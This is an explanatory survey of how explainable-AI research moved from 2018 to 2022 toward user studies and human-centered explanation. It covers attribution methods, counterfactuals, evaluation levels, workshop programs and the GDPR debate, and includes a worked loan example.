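# How explainable-AI workshops turned to user studies and human-centered explanation, 2018–2022

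## What is a model explanation, and who was studying it in 2018?

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the behavior of AI systems understandable to people. Many researchers use "interpretability" to mean the same thing. The subject goes back to expert systems, which were programs that reasoned from hand-written rules. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2021) describes the current work as a second wave set off by machine learning. A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to examples. For instance, a model might take a loan application and return a probability that the applicant will repay. Nobody wrote the rule that connects the application to the probability, and often nobody can state it.

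Some models are simple enough to read directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) gives a rule list that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years, which an algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and anyone with more than three priors, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. A sparse linear model is also readable because it adds up points for a few features. In another of Rudin's examples, a prisoner gets a point for release between the ages of 18 and 24, loses one for release at 40 or later, and can get three more for past arrests. A total of 1 means a 50% risk of re-arrest, and a total of 4 means a risk of about 95%.

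A black box is a model that people cannot read. Some, such as deep neural networks, are too complicated for anyone to follow. Others are trade secrets, such as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors, yet its error rates on the Broward County data are close to those of the three rules above.

Researchers usually explain a black-box model with a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces after training. Rudin objects to this practice. "Explanations must be wrong", she writes, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it, and one that matches nine times out of ten misleads in the tenth case. She also denies that readable models are much less accurate when the data consist of meaningful features such as age or income. Liao and Varshney largely agree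 about accuracy but still see uses for approximate explanations. Rough rules may be enough for someone who only wants to predict the next output, though someone diagnosing a fault may need the exact causal chain. Who is right depends partly on how people use approximate explanations, which few researchers had studied by 2018.

### The main kinds of explanation

Feature attribution scores each input feature by how much it contributed to one output. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies. Feature attribution was the most common kind of explanation in those papers, and two methods, LIME and SHAP, appeared repeatedly.

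*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). To explain how a classifier labeled a document, LIME makes thousands of copies with random words missing and runs each copy through the classifier. It then fits a small linear model to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights of that small model are the explanation. For images, it uses patches of similar pixels instead of words. The explanation describes the classifier only near one input, and it may not be faithful if the classifier behaves erratically even there.

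SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Start from the model's average prediction, reveal the applicant's features one at a time, record how far each one moves the prediction, and average over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that among explanations that add up one effect per feature, only this division meets three conditions:

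- The effects, together with the starting value, sum to the model's output.
- A missing feature gets zero.
- If a model changes so that a feature contributes more, or the same, whatever the other features are, its score does not fall.

For images, researchers usually draw the attribution as a saliency map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman made an early version in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) by computing the derivative of a class score (such as "dog") with respect to every pixel. The brightest pixels are those where a tiny change would move the score most. The map shows which parts of the picture the score is sensitive to, but not what the network does with them. Rudin illustrates this with a pair of maps in which the evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky looks nearly the same as the evidence that it shows a transverse flute.

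Counterfactual explanations came out of a legal argument. Some lawyers read the European Union's data-protection regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, as granting a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, thought it granted no such binding right, and doubted that a layperson could understand much of a model's internals. They proposed telling people the smallest change in the facts that would have led to a different decision. In their example, a lender refuses someone with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. The lender can tell the applicant this without disclosing how the model works.

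One can also explain a prediction by pointing to data. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, sort these example-based methods by what the example is for. A similar case is the training item closest to the one being explained; a prototype is typical of its class; an influential instance is a training item that strongly affected the model. *RelatIF* (2020) credits Koh and Liang with applying the idea of influential instances to black-box models in 2017, and adds that the most influential examples can leave an end user unsatisfied. Examples are easy to understand, but people can misread them. If the model matches two objects because both are round, a person may think it matched them because both are red.

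### One refused loan, worked through

Suppose a lender's model has three features. It gives one point for every £1,000 of income, takes away two for every £1,000 of debt, and adds one for each year in the current job. Applicants with 30 points or more get the loan. One applicant earns £30,000, owes £12,000 and has held her job for nine years. She scores 30 − 24 + 9 = 15, and the lender refuses her.

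Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent features, each feature's SHAP attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, or wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ).

| Feature | Points per unit | This applicant | Average applicant | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (£1,000s) | +1 | 30 | 42 | −12 |
| Debt (£1,000s) | −2 | 12 | 8 | −8 |
| Years in job | +1 | 9 | 6 | +3 |
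| Total | | 15 | 32 | −17 |

The average applicant scores 32, and she scores 15, which is 17 points lower. Her income lowered her score the most, followed by her debt, and her steady job raised it a little.

A counterfactual for the same case is that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 and everything else unchanged. She would also have got it with debts of £4,500. In pounds, the second change is half the size of the first, even though income has the larger attribution. Which one counts as "closest" depends on the measure of distance, which Wachter and colleagues leave to be chosen case by case. They suggest that several different counterfactuals will often be more informative than one.

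Attributions also depend on the choice of comparison group. The same woman could be compared with applicants in a poorer but thriftier town, where average income is £36,000, average debt is £5,000 and average time in the job is still six years. The average score is again 32, but her attributions are now −6 for income, −14 for debt and +3 for the job. Debt is now the main reason for her low score, although neither she nor the model has changed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces this to the theorem behind SHAP, which gives a unique division only after someone has fixed how to value the model's output when some features are unknown. Choosing the comparison group is part of that step.

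### True of the model, or useful to a person?

Both explanations of the refusal are true of the model, and anyone can check them against the three weights. How useful they are depends on who is reading them. The applicant might use the counterfactual to decide to pay down her debt, but a data scientist hunting for a bug would get less out of it. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach make the same point about loan refusals in general in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*.

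An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They use a hypothetical case to show that an explanation can be useful but false. Imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the classifier reached its answer. An explanation can also be faithful but useless. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, note that a complete list of a network's parameters is perfectly faithful, but no user could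 do anything with it.

So the two properties need separate tests. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that people should not judge faithfulness, since anyone who could tell whether an explanation fits the model would not need the explanation. Researchers can instead test faithfulness on models whose workings they already know. Ribeiro and colleagues trained readable classifiers that used at most ten features for any one text, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those features.

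Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, developed a test that also works on deep networks. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. A faithful map should change, since the network has lost everything it learned. Maps from the plain gradient changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant, stayed the same and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model. A reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), accepted the principle but showed that the outcome depends on the images. Guided Backpropagation passed on tasks built so that only one of several objects in the picture decided the label. The test is more useful for identifying bad methods than for confirming that a method is good.

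An explanation's usefulness has to be tested with people, and the results may not match its scores on faithfulness tests. When Colin and colleagues compared the two, none of the faithfulness scores they used predicted which saliency methods would help a human user.

### Conferences, workshops and what each field rewards

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at annual conferences, and in 2018 research on explanation was spread across several largely unconnected ones. Rong and colleagues cite the complaint that XAI was developing separately in machine learning and in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers. The two fields also used different terms, with HCI researchers tending to write about "intelligibility", a term that Wortman Vaughan and Wallach trace to 2001.

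The main machine-learning venues here are ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems). The contributions most valued there are new methods, theorems and better results on standard tests. The SHAP paper, published at NeurIPS in 2017, fits this pattern. It offers a unifying definition, a uniqueness proof and faster ways to estimate the scores, with user studies as supporting evidence.

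CHI (the Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems) is the largest HCI conference, and IUI (Intelligent User Interfaces) is a smaller one on the border with AI. At both, a paper's sole contribution can be a finding about people, without a new algorithm. Liao and Varshney describe one such study, in which Liao and others interviewed 20 designers and collected more than 50 questions that users ask about AI products. When HCI researchers evaluate an explanation, their final measure is usually how well the user performs the task.

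FAccT (the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) first met in 2018. It brings together computer scientists, lawyers, and social scientists, and an audit of a deployed system or an argument about who is responsible for a decision can count as much as a technical result.

Machine-learning conferences also host workshops, usually a day long, which outside researchers propose and run alongside the main program. In its call for the 2022 workshops, NeurIPS described them as informal places to discuss unfinished work and where a field might go next. Papers in the main program go through full peer review and appear in the proceedings. Workshop papers are usually shorter, get a lighter review and often stay out of the proceedings, so researchers can publish a fuller version later. For example, an early version of Rudin's argument against black boxes, with "Please" at the front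 of the title, appeared at a workshop. Workshop programs are therefore an early sign of what a community cares about, but acceptance at a workshop is weaker evidence that a result is sound.

### The parts of a user study

A user study collects data from people who use or judge an explanation. In a well-known early one, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, first without explanations and then with LIME explanations. Ten students trusted the classifier before seeing the explanations and three did afterwards, while the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Because every student answered the same questions about the same images twice, some of the change may have come from the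 second look.

A controlled study deals with that problem by comparing conditions, which are versions of the task that differ in a known respect. Colin and colleagues used three. Some participants saw the classifier's predictions with an explanation, and a baseline group saw the predictions alone. A control group saw pictures with highlighting that marked whatever stands out to the eye and contained no information about the classifier. Without the control group, a researcher could not tell whether people learned from the content of the explanation or merely looked harder because something was highlighted. Psychologists would call this highlighting a placebo. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) uses the same arrangement for text, giving one group no explanation, another an empty explanation and a third advice it can act on.

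Researchers can also vary two things at once. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach describe a study in which laypeople estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features, and participants either saw its weights or did not, making four conditions. Each participant first guessed what the model would predict (a test of simulatability), then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. Since the apartments and predictions were identical in all four conditions, any difference in behavior had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

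A little over half of the studies that Rong and colleagues reviewed used a between-subjects design, in which each participant met only one condition. About 30% used a within-subjects design, in which everyone went through all the conditions, and the rest mixed the two. A within-subjects study needs fewer people, but the order of conditions matters because what participants learn in one can carry over into the next.

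Most large user studies recruit crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks through websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific. Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 of them at $1.40 each for five to eight minutes' work, a rate that lets researchers fill many conditions. Domain experts such as doctors are closer to the people who would rely on an explanation in practice, but *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) notes that they are much harder to recruit. Two of the medical studies in the review by Rong and colleagues had fourteen professionals and five radiologists, respectively. Samples that small would reveal only a very large effect, so a null result is little evidence that there was no effect.

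## How did the workshop programs change between 2016 and 2022?

Between 2016 and 2022, the main machine-learning workshop on interpretability kept most of its agenda, while other researchers founded new workshops about the people who receive explanations. The calls for papers and the programs show this fairly clearly, but they are weaker evidence on whether researchers ran more studies with people, because most of the paper lists give only titles.

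### The interpretability workshop at ICML

The Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI) first met in New York in June 2016, alongside ICML. The *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Kim, Malioutov and Varshney, 2016) cont

ain 24 papers. Judging by their titles, most present either a model that people can read, such as a small set of Boolean rules, or a way to explain one that they cannot. A few are about law or concepts, including one on European Union rules and the "right to explanation". Only one title clearly indicates data from people. That paper examines whether humans and deep networks look at the same regions of an image when they answer questions about it, but does not test an explanation on anyone.

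The 2017 workshop, in Sydney, was smaller. The *Proceedings of the 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Kim, Malioutov and colleagues, 2017) contains nine papers, and none of their titles clearly indicates a study of people. Adrian Weller of the University of Cambridge joined the editors that year and moderated the closing discussion. ICML's *Panel Discussion* (2017) lists four machine-learning researchers as panelists: Tony Jebara, Bernhard Schölkopf, Been Kim and Kush Varshney.

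In the 2017 description of ICML's *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)*, the organizers wrote that doctors, judges and business executives increasingly rely on predictive models, and that an accurate black box gives them little comfort. They proposed developing methods that produce models both readable and accurate. Although the organizers were motivated by the needs of decision makers, they mostly invited work on algorithms. Of the ten topics in the description, one concerns psychology (how humans learn concepts) and none concerns testing explanations on users.

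*Proceedings of the 2018 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Kim, Varshney and Weller, 2018) contains 17 papers from the meeting in Stockholm. Judging by their titles, ten present or analyze a technique, such as a neural version of decision trees or a way to define "local" for explanations like LIME's. Two more assess existing explanation methods, one for robustness and one with a benchmark.

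One of the 17 papers clearly reports data from participants. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach asked whether people's trust in an algorithm depends on the accuracy they are told it has, which is a different question from what an explanation of its output does for them. Another paper that year, *Interpretable to Whom?*, proposed a way to analyze systems by the roles of the people around them. The question of who needs an explanation was therefore on the WHI program three years before it became the central question at a CHI workshop.

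In 2019, instead of holding WHI on its own, its organizers joined those of a workshop on interactive data analysis to run ICML's *Human In the Loop Learning (HILL)* (2019). The new name referred to people, but often as part of the learning process. In active learning, for example, an algorithm selects the examples whose labels would help it most, and a person labels them. That person supplies data for the model and need not read any explanation of it. The joint call did, however, invite work on testing interactive systems for data analysis. The interpretability part of the day consisted of an hour of contributed talks and a 75-minute discussion of California's Senate Bill 10, on releasing or detaining people before trial.

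WHI returned under its own name in July 2020 and was held online. The description on ICML's website repeats the opening of the 2017 text almost word for word, with "AI systems" in place of "predictive models". It adds a sentence on interpretability as a bridge to research on machine reasoning and planning.

The longer call that ICML (2020) circulated by email differs more. It repeats all ten of the 2017 topics with small changes of wording and adds three: experience of deploying interpretability at scale, transparent models that auditors can check, and interdisciplinary work on transparency. The organizers also announced a special focus on "Interpretability in Practice" and asked for the requirements of specific groups such as lawyers, policymakers, finance experts and medical professionals. The five invited speakers included Mason Kortz of Harvard Law School, Li Xuchun of the Monetary Authority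 of Singapore, and Sandra Wachter, first author of the proposal for counterfactual explanations.

This change toward deployment and regulation does not show in the two website descriptions. None of the 13 topics in the 2020 call is about whether explanations help the people who read them, although the organizers accepted some work of that kind. One spotlight paper tested ways of choosing a series of explanations to suit the reader's mental model, and drew lessons for experiments with people. On the technical side, *CRUDS* (Downs, Chu and colleagues, 2020) presented a method for generating counterfactual explanations.

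In the same month, Bhatt, Weller and Xiang, three of the seven organizers of WHI 2020, also published *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020) with McKane Andrus. The paper came out of a separate event, where mixed groups discussed finance, healthcare, media and social services and had to agree on a definition of explainability. One of the resulting definitions ties explainability to a particular stakeholder, context and goal. Organizers at CHI took a similar position the following year.

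### New workshops at IUI, CHI and NeurIPS

A series on explaining smart systems to their users began at IUI in 2018, WHI's third year. It was first called Explainable Smart Systems (ExSS) and later Transparency and Explanations in Smart Systems (TExSS). The 2021 call, which Lee (2020) circulated as *IUI workshop on Explainable AI for Fairness & Social Justice*, is mostly a list of questions about design and use, including what explanations should look like, who should see them, whether transparency can hurt the user's experience, and how to measure whether an explanation works. The list includes hardly any of the kinds of model and method that WHI had asked its authors for.

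CHI hosted a workshop on human-centered machine learning in 2019, where explanation was a minor subject. Its *Workshop Program* has 14 position papers and 14 posters. Three of the position papers were in a panel on explainable AI, and the other panels covered conversation with AI systems, machine learning for end users, and design. One of the three was *On Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI systems*, by Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech. Q. Vera Liao, then at IBM Research, spoke in another panel about collaboration between people and AI. In 2021, Ehsan, Riedl and Liao were running a CHI workshop on explanation alone.

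The Human-Centric Machine Learning workshop met at NeurIPS in December 2019. It invited researchers from HCI, psychology, sociology, ethics and law as well as machine learning, and its topics included interpretability, fairness, privacy and a legal framework that would let people dispute automated decisions (NeurIPS, 2019). "Human-centric" here refers mostly to the people a decision affects. A paper could fit the workshop well without discussing how people use explanations, so "human-centric" in a workshop's title is a poor guide to how many user studies were on the program.

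Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI), which first met at CHI in May 2021, was the workshop that dealt most directly with explanation and its audience. In the workshop proposal, *Operationalizing Human-Centered Perspectives in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Mara and colleagues (2021) complained that machine-learning researchers often design explanations from their own intuitions rather than the needs of the intended audience. They organized the subject around who needs an explanation, why, and where. None of their eight guiding questions concerns a particular type of model or explanation algorithm. Two are about evaluation: how to develop methods that carry over from one setting to another, and what might go wrong if the field standardizes its measures.

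The organizers of the first HCXAI workshop, in 2021, expected about 30 participants and set a maximum of 40. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, the proposal for the second edition (Ehsan, Wintersberger and colleagues, 2022), reports that more than 100 people from over 14 countries came. The organizers accepted 24 of more than 50 submissions that first year. By their later count, the 2021 and 2022 editions together had over 220 participants from over 18 countries and over 110 submissions, so interest held up in the second year and probably grew a little.

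These figures show far more demand than the organizers had planned for. This may be partly because both editions were online, with no travel costs and no limit on room size. The organizers credited the format with bringing in people from the Global South. The attendance figures don't show participants' professional backgrounds. The organizers advertised on the mailing lists of CHI and IUI as well as those of NeurIPS and AAAI, a general AI conference, and they described the first year's participants as coming from a mix of fields that included machine learning, law, psychology and public policy.

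The Human-Centered AI (HCAI) workshop brought similar concerns back to a machine-learning conference. It met online during NeurIPS in December 2021 and again in December 2022. Explanation was a small part of it. The 2021 workshop page lists fifteen suggested themes, one of which combines explainability with transparency and trust (NeurIPS, 2021). User research and evaluation are separate themes, although neither had been one at WHI. Of the 40 papers that year, six have "explanation", "explainability" or "XAI" in the title.

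In 2022, one of the eight panels was on explainable AI. NeurIPS's *Program* lists 56 papers, including seven in the sessions on explainable AI and seven in the sessions on large models, such as those that write code or generate images from a text prompt. So by the time NeurIPS had a broad human-centered program, its authors were already taking a human-centered approach to much more than explanation.

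### How many papers reported data from people?

In the table below, a paper counts if its title or abstract plainly shows that the authors collected data from people by experiment, interview, survey or observation. For WHI from 2016 to 2018, the names listed are the proceedings editors. A dash means the call, proposal or program gives no organizers or no list of papers to count.

| Year | Workshop | Organizers | Papers with data from people |
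|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | WHI (ICML) | Kim, Malioutov, Varshney | 1 of 24 (4%), by title |
| 2017 | WHI (ICML) | Kim, Malioutov, Varshney, Weller | 0 of 9, by title |
| 2018 | WHI (ICML) | Kim, Varshney, Weller | 1 of 17 (6%), by title |
| 2019 | HILL (ICML) | Kim, Varshney, Weller and seven others | – |
| 2019 | Human-centered machine learning (CHI) | – | 1 of 28 (4%), by title |
| 2019 | Human-Centric Machine Learning (NeurIPS) | – | – |
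| 2020 | WHI (ICML) | Bhatt, Dhurandhar, Kim, Varshney, Wei, Weller, Xiang | – |
| 2021 | TExSS (IUI) | Smith-Renner, Lim, Stumpf and seven others | – |
| 2021 | HCXAI (CHI) | Ehsan, Wintersberger, Liao, Riedl, Wachter and three others | – |
| 2021 | HCAI (NeurIPS) | Muller, Weller and six others | 6 of 40 (15%), by title |
| 2022 | HCXAI (CHI) | Ehsan, Wintersberger, Liao, Riedl, Daumé and three others | – |
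| 2022 | HCAI (NeurIPS) | Muller, Liao, Daumé and four others | 13 of 56 (23%), by abstract |

Most of the rise in the last column, from almost nothing to nearly a quarter, may come from the switch from titles to abstracts. Of the 13 papers counted for HCAI 2022, only *Is It Really Useful?*, whose subtitle includes the words "An Observation Study", would have qualified by its title alone. The other twelve titles are inconclusive. *Closing the Creator-Consumer Gap in XAI*, for instance, sounds like pure argument but reports interviews with 20 users of a real AI application.

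Judged by titles alone, HCAI 2022 would score 1 of 56, lower than WHI in 2018. The WHI figures are therefore minimums, since some of those papers may well contain a small user test that the title does not mention. The same is true of HCAI 2021, where one paper on how human-centered design can shape AI that starts from data drew on interviews and design sessions with practitioners, but its title does not mention them. The count is not enough to establish that the share of papers with human participants rose.

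WHI in 2020 asked for papers of four to six pages, while HCAI in 2022 asked for position papers of one or two, according to NeurIPS's submission rules. That left authors little room to report any data they had. They could also post only the title, abstract and names on the workshop's site instead of the full text, according to a notice from the International Society for Presence Research (ISPR's *Call*, 2022). For both reasons, 23% probably understates how many of these authors were working with people.

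Five more of the 2022 abstracts are borderline. One compares human and AI explanations of judgments about sexism but does not make clear where the human explanations came from. In another, researchers trained a model on 638,180 human judgments of how alike faces look. Including all five would bring the share to 18 of 56, or 32%.

The abstracts of the 13 papers from 2022 describe five experiments, four interview studies, and four pilots, observations or small trials of a tool. The largest study, which has little to do with explanation, compared instructions for labeling medical images. It tested 156 professional annotators and 708 crowdworkers, and found that adding example images helped while adding more text did not.

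Only two of the 13 were in the sessions on explainable AI, and both used interviews. One is the study of 20 users. In the other, Lakkaraju and colleagues interviewed doctors, other healthcare professionals and policymakers, who often found one-off explanations unsatisfying and wanted to be able to ask questions. No abstract in those sessions reports an experiment in which some people got an explanation and others did not. The closest study was in the sessions on large models, where Vasconcelos and colleagues tested two ways of highlighting doubtful parts of AI-written code on 30 participants, though it is debatable whether such highlighting is an explanation. Participants worked faster when the highlights marked the parts a programmer would probably edit than when they marked the parts to which the model gave a low probability.

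So a workshop could be human-centered without including many controlled tests. The organizers wanted to know what people need from an explanation. Interviews are a reasonable way to start finding out, but they cannot show whether an explanation improves anyone's decisions.

### Was it a turn?

Most of what was new by 2022 came from workshops that had not existed in 2016, and HCI researchers played a large part in starting them. The topics at WHI stayed mostly the same between 2017 and 2020, but they should have changed if machine-learning researchers as a group had changed their minds about explanation. Judging by the programs, it would be misleading to describe this as a turn within one community.

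The communities overlapped, though. Weller helped run WHI in 2017, 2018 and 2020, the merged workshop in 2019, and HCAI in 2021. Liao co-organized HCXAI in both years, reviewed papers for HCAI in 2021 and joined its organizers in 2022. Hal Daumé III, who co-organized HCXAI in 2022, is also on that year's list of HCAI organizers (NeurIPS, 2022). Wachter was an invited speaker at WHI in 2020 and co-organized HCXAI in 2021. Varshney, who had been with WHI from the start, wrote the 2021 review *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* with Liao. Sharing an employer may have helped them collaborate, since the workshop documents from 2020 and 2021 list both at IBM Research.

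Some speakers and authors from WHI later took part in HCAI. Rudin gave an invited talk at WHI in 2018 and was a featured speaker at HCAI in 2021. Fernanda Viégas, who works on data visualization, spoke at WHI in 2018 and gave a keynote at HCAI in 2022. Wortman Vaughan, who co-authored the one clear user study at WHI in 2018, co-authored one paper at HCAI in 2021 and three in 2022.

Nobody who organized WHI also organized HCXAI in 2021 or 2022, although these were the two workshops that dealt most with explanation. They were connected indirectly, through co-authors, invited speakers and the workshop at NeurIPS. Ehsan and Riedl presented papers at the NeurIPS workshop in both years, so HCI researchers were bringing their questions to a machine-learning audience while some machine-learning researchers were starting to work on the same questions.

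## Why did researchers begin to call for tests with people?

Been Kim, who had helped run WHI since its first year, was an early critic of how her field judged explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that evaluation mostly relied on "you'll know it when you see it". Some researchers showed that a system was useful in an application and concluded that people must be able to interpret it. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as rule lists or sparse linear models, and then looked for the most accurate model in that class. Researchers could not use either approach to tell whether a model with few features is easier to understand than one with few prototypes.

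Doshi-Velez and Kim thought that some systems, such as those that sort mail by postal code, need no explanation because mistakes matter little or long use has shown that the system works. They thought people need explanations when nobody can write down everything they want from a system. For example, a clinical model might be built to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. They defined interpretability as the ability to present something to a human in understandable terms, so testing it had to involve people at some point.

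### Three levels of evaluation

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation on real users doing the real task. If a model is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, researchers measure how well doctors diagnose it using the model. As a demanding baseline, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested measuring how much an explanation written by another person helps with the same task.

Human-grounded evaluation still tests explanations with people, but on simpler tasks. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, use an explanation to predict a model's output, or say what would have to change to get a different output. Laypeople can do these tasks, so researchers can recruit more participants for less money. Simplified tasks also suit general questions, such as which explanations people understand best when short of time.

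Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human participants, so researchers do not have to pay anyone or obtain ethics approval. They choose a formal property as a proxy for quality, such as the number of features in a linear model, and show that a new method scores better on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered this most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the property. They also accepted it for methods that were not yet mature and for cases where an experiment would be unethical.

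In 2017, few researchers could meet the condition about earlier experiments. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018) adopted the new terms and noted how few studies had tested XAI on people. Without such studies, researchers who shortened a rule list could not show that people understood it better. The paper that called for user studies also gave researchers a way to avoid them, because it exempted immature methods and almost any new method is immature.

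Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted results from each of the three levels to be checked against the others. They imagined a large table with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns, where each cell recorded how well the method worked for the task. Patterns in the table would suggest which features of a task matter, and researchers could then test those features more cheaply in simplified experiments. They admitted that filling in the table would be expensive, since every cell needs a study in a real application.

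### Were researchers explaining models to themselves?

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, traced the problem further back, to the people who designed the explanations. They borrowed an argument from the software designer Alan Cooper, who had blamed bad software on programmers who design for themselves. They argued that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what makes a good explanation for everyone else.

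To see whether this was happening, they scanned 23 papers on the reading list of a 2017 XAI workshop at IJCAI, a general AI conference. The list held related work that people had sent in at the organizers' request, not the workshop's own papers, so it shows what researchers considered relevant. One item was a survey of psychology and five were off topic. The other 17 divide as follows.

| | Yes | No | Unclear or not applicable |
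|---|---|---|---|
| Cites social-science research on explanation | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| Reports a test with people | 4 | 10 | 3 |

Miller and colleagues overstated their findings when they concluded that serious experiments on human behavior were not taking place. By their own count, four of the 14 papers that could have reported a test did so, including the LIME paper, which they praised. None of those four cited the social-science research, and none of the three papers that cited it and proposed a method tested the method on people. With numbers this small, though, chance alone would produce such a split about a third of the time.

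Miller and colleagues called their scan illustrative, and it could not have shown that explanations designed without psychology research failed anyone. LIME's inventors, for example, had worked out what people needed through their own experiments. Miller and colleagues also did not want experiments with people in every paper, and they accepted other tests as valid, especially early in a method's development.

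### What people expect from an explanation

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017; journal version 2019), Miller reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to set out what he thought AI researchers were missing. His main findings were that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social.

An explanation is contrastive because people who ask why something happened usually mean "why this and not that?" Someone who asks why Mr. Jones opened the window may want to know why he didn't turn on the air conditioning instead. "Because he was hot" is then a poor answer, since being hot would explain either choice. Miller also imagines a program that identifies spiders and insects. If a user asks why it labeled a picture a spider and not a beetle, the program should mention the eight legs. It can leave out the missing stinger, which would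 matter only to someone who had expected a bee.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) credits the review with starting a new line of research in both machine learning and HCI. It also warns against confusing counterfactual explanations with contrastive ones, which explain the difference between two outcomes, such as two possible treatments. The distinction is less clear when only two outcomes are possible, as when a loan is approved or denied.

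Explanations are selective because people rarely want the full chain of causes. They pick one or two causes, and tend to favor those that are recent, unusual or under someone's control. An adult can tell a child why a bouncing ball stops, for example, without going back to the Big Bang. Miller adds that a statistical pattern is an unsatisfying explanation unless it comes with a cause.

Finally, explanations are social. The explainer adjusts them to what the listener seems to know, and the listener can ask for more. In the spider example, the user asks how the program determined that there are eight legs, and it highlights them in the picture. A printed list of LIME weights is the same for every reader and doesn't allow follow-up questions.

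Most of this evidence comes from studies of how people explain things to each other. Miller expected it to apply to machines too, partly because people attribute human traits to them, but only experiments could show whether it does. People may also like explanations that don't help them. According to Miller and colleagues, people disproportionately prefer simple explanations to more probable ones, and the truth of the stated cause is not their main concern. A designer who followed those preferences might produce explanations that people like but that are wrong. The review is therefore more useful for deciding what to test than for designing explanations.

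### Did the fields know each other's work?

In *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems* (CHI 2018), Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues tried to measure how far apart the fields were. They chose 104 papers by hand, found 261 more by keyword, and cut the total to 289. Then they collected 12,412 papers that cited these and mapped the 289, placing two close together if many later papers cited both. They picked out 28 clusters and grouped them into nine communities.

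Research on recommender systems, software agents and devices that sense their surroundings was closely connected, while work on algorithmic fairness and interpretable classifiers was developing mostly on its own. Recent papers on interpretable machine learning also had few links to the older work on explaining expert systems. Within HCI, research on interaction design had little connection to cognitive psychology. Researchers who worked on smart devices and software agents emphasized trials with real users, but those who worked on fairness and interpretable models mostly used standard datasets.

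Abdul and colleagues drew the boundaries between clusters by eye, but an automatic method gave a similar picture, with 33 clusters. Their choice of core papers is a bigger worry, because they added to it when a topic they expected was missing. The map also measures only whether other papers cite two fields together, which is narrower than whether the fields cite each other. A young field will look isolated at first because few people have had time to cite it alongside anything else. The map cannot show that isolation made the explanations worse. For that claim, Abdul and colleagues relied mainly on earlier critics, including Doshi-Velez and Kim, and on their own reading as HCI researchers who were arguing that HCI should take the lead.

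### The European "right to explanation"

Researchers also felt pressure from European law. In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, a paper on the first WHI program, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) wrote that the GDPR would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. Doshi-Velez and Kim treated this reading as settled, arguing that rigorous evaluation was urgent because European law would require explanations by 2018.

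Some lawyers disagreed, as Wachter and colleagues did when they proposed counterfactuals. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) points out that Article 22, on automated decisions, is mainly a right to stop the processing unless a human reviews the decision. The article's minimum safeguards are human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a chance to contest the result. Only Recital 71, in the preamble, mentions an explanation of the decision. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) also lists exceptions for decisions that are connected with a contract, authorized by EU law or without legal effects.

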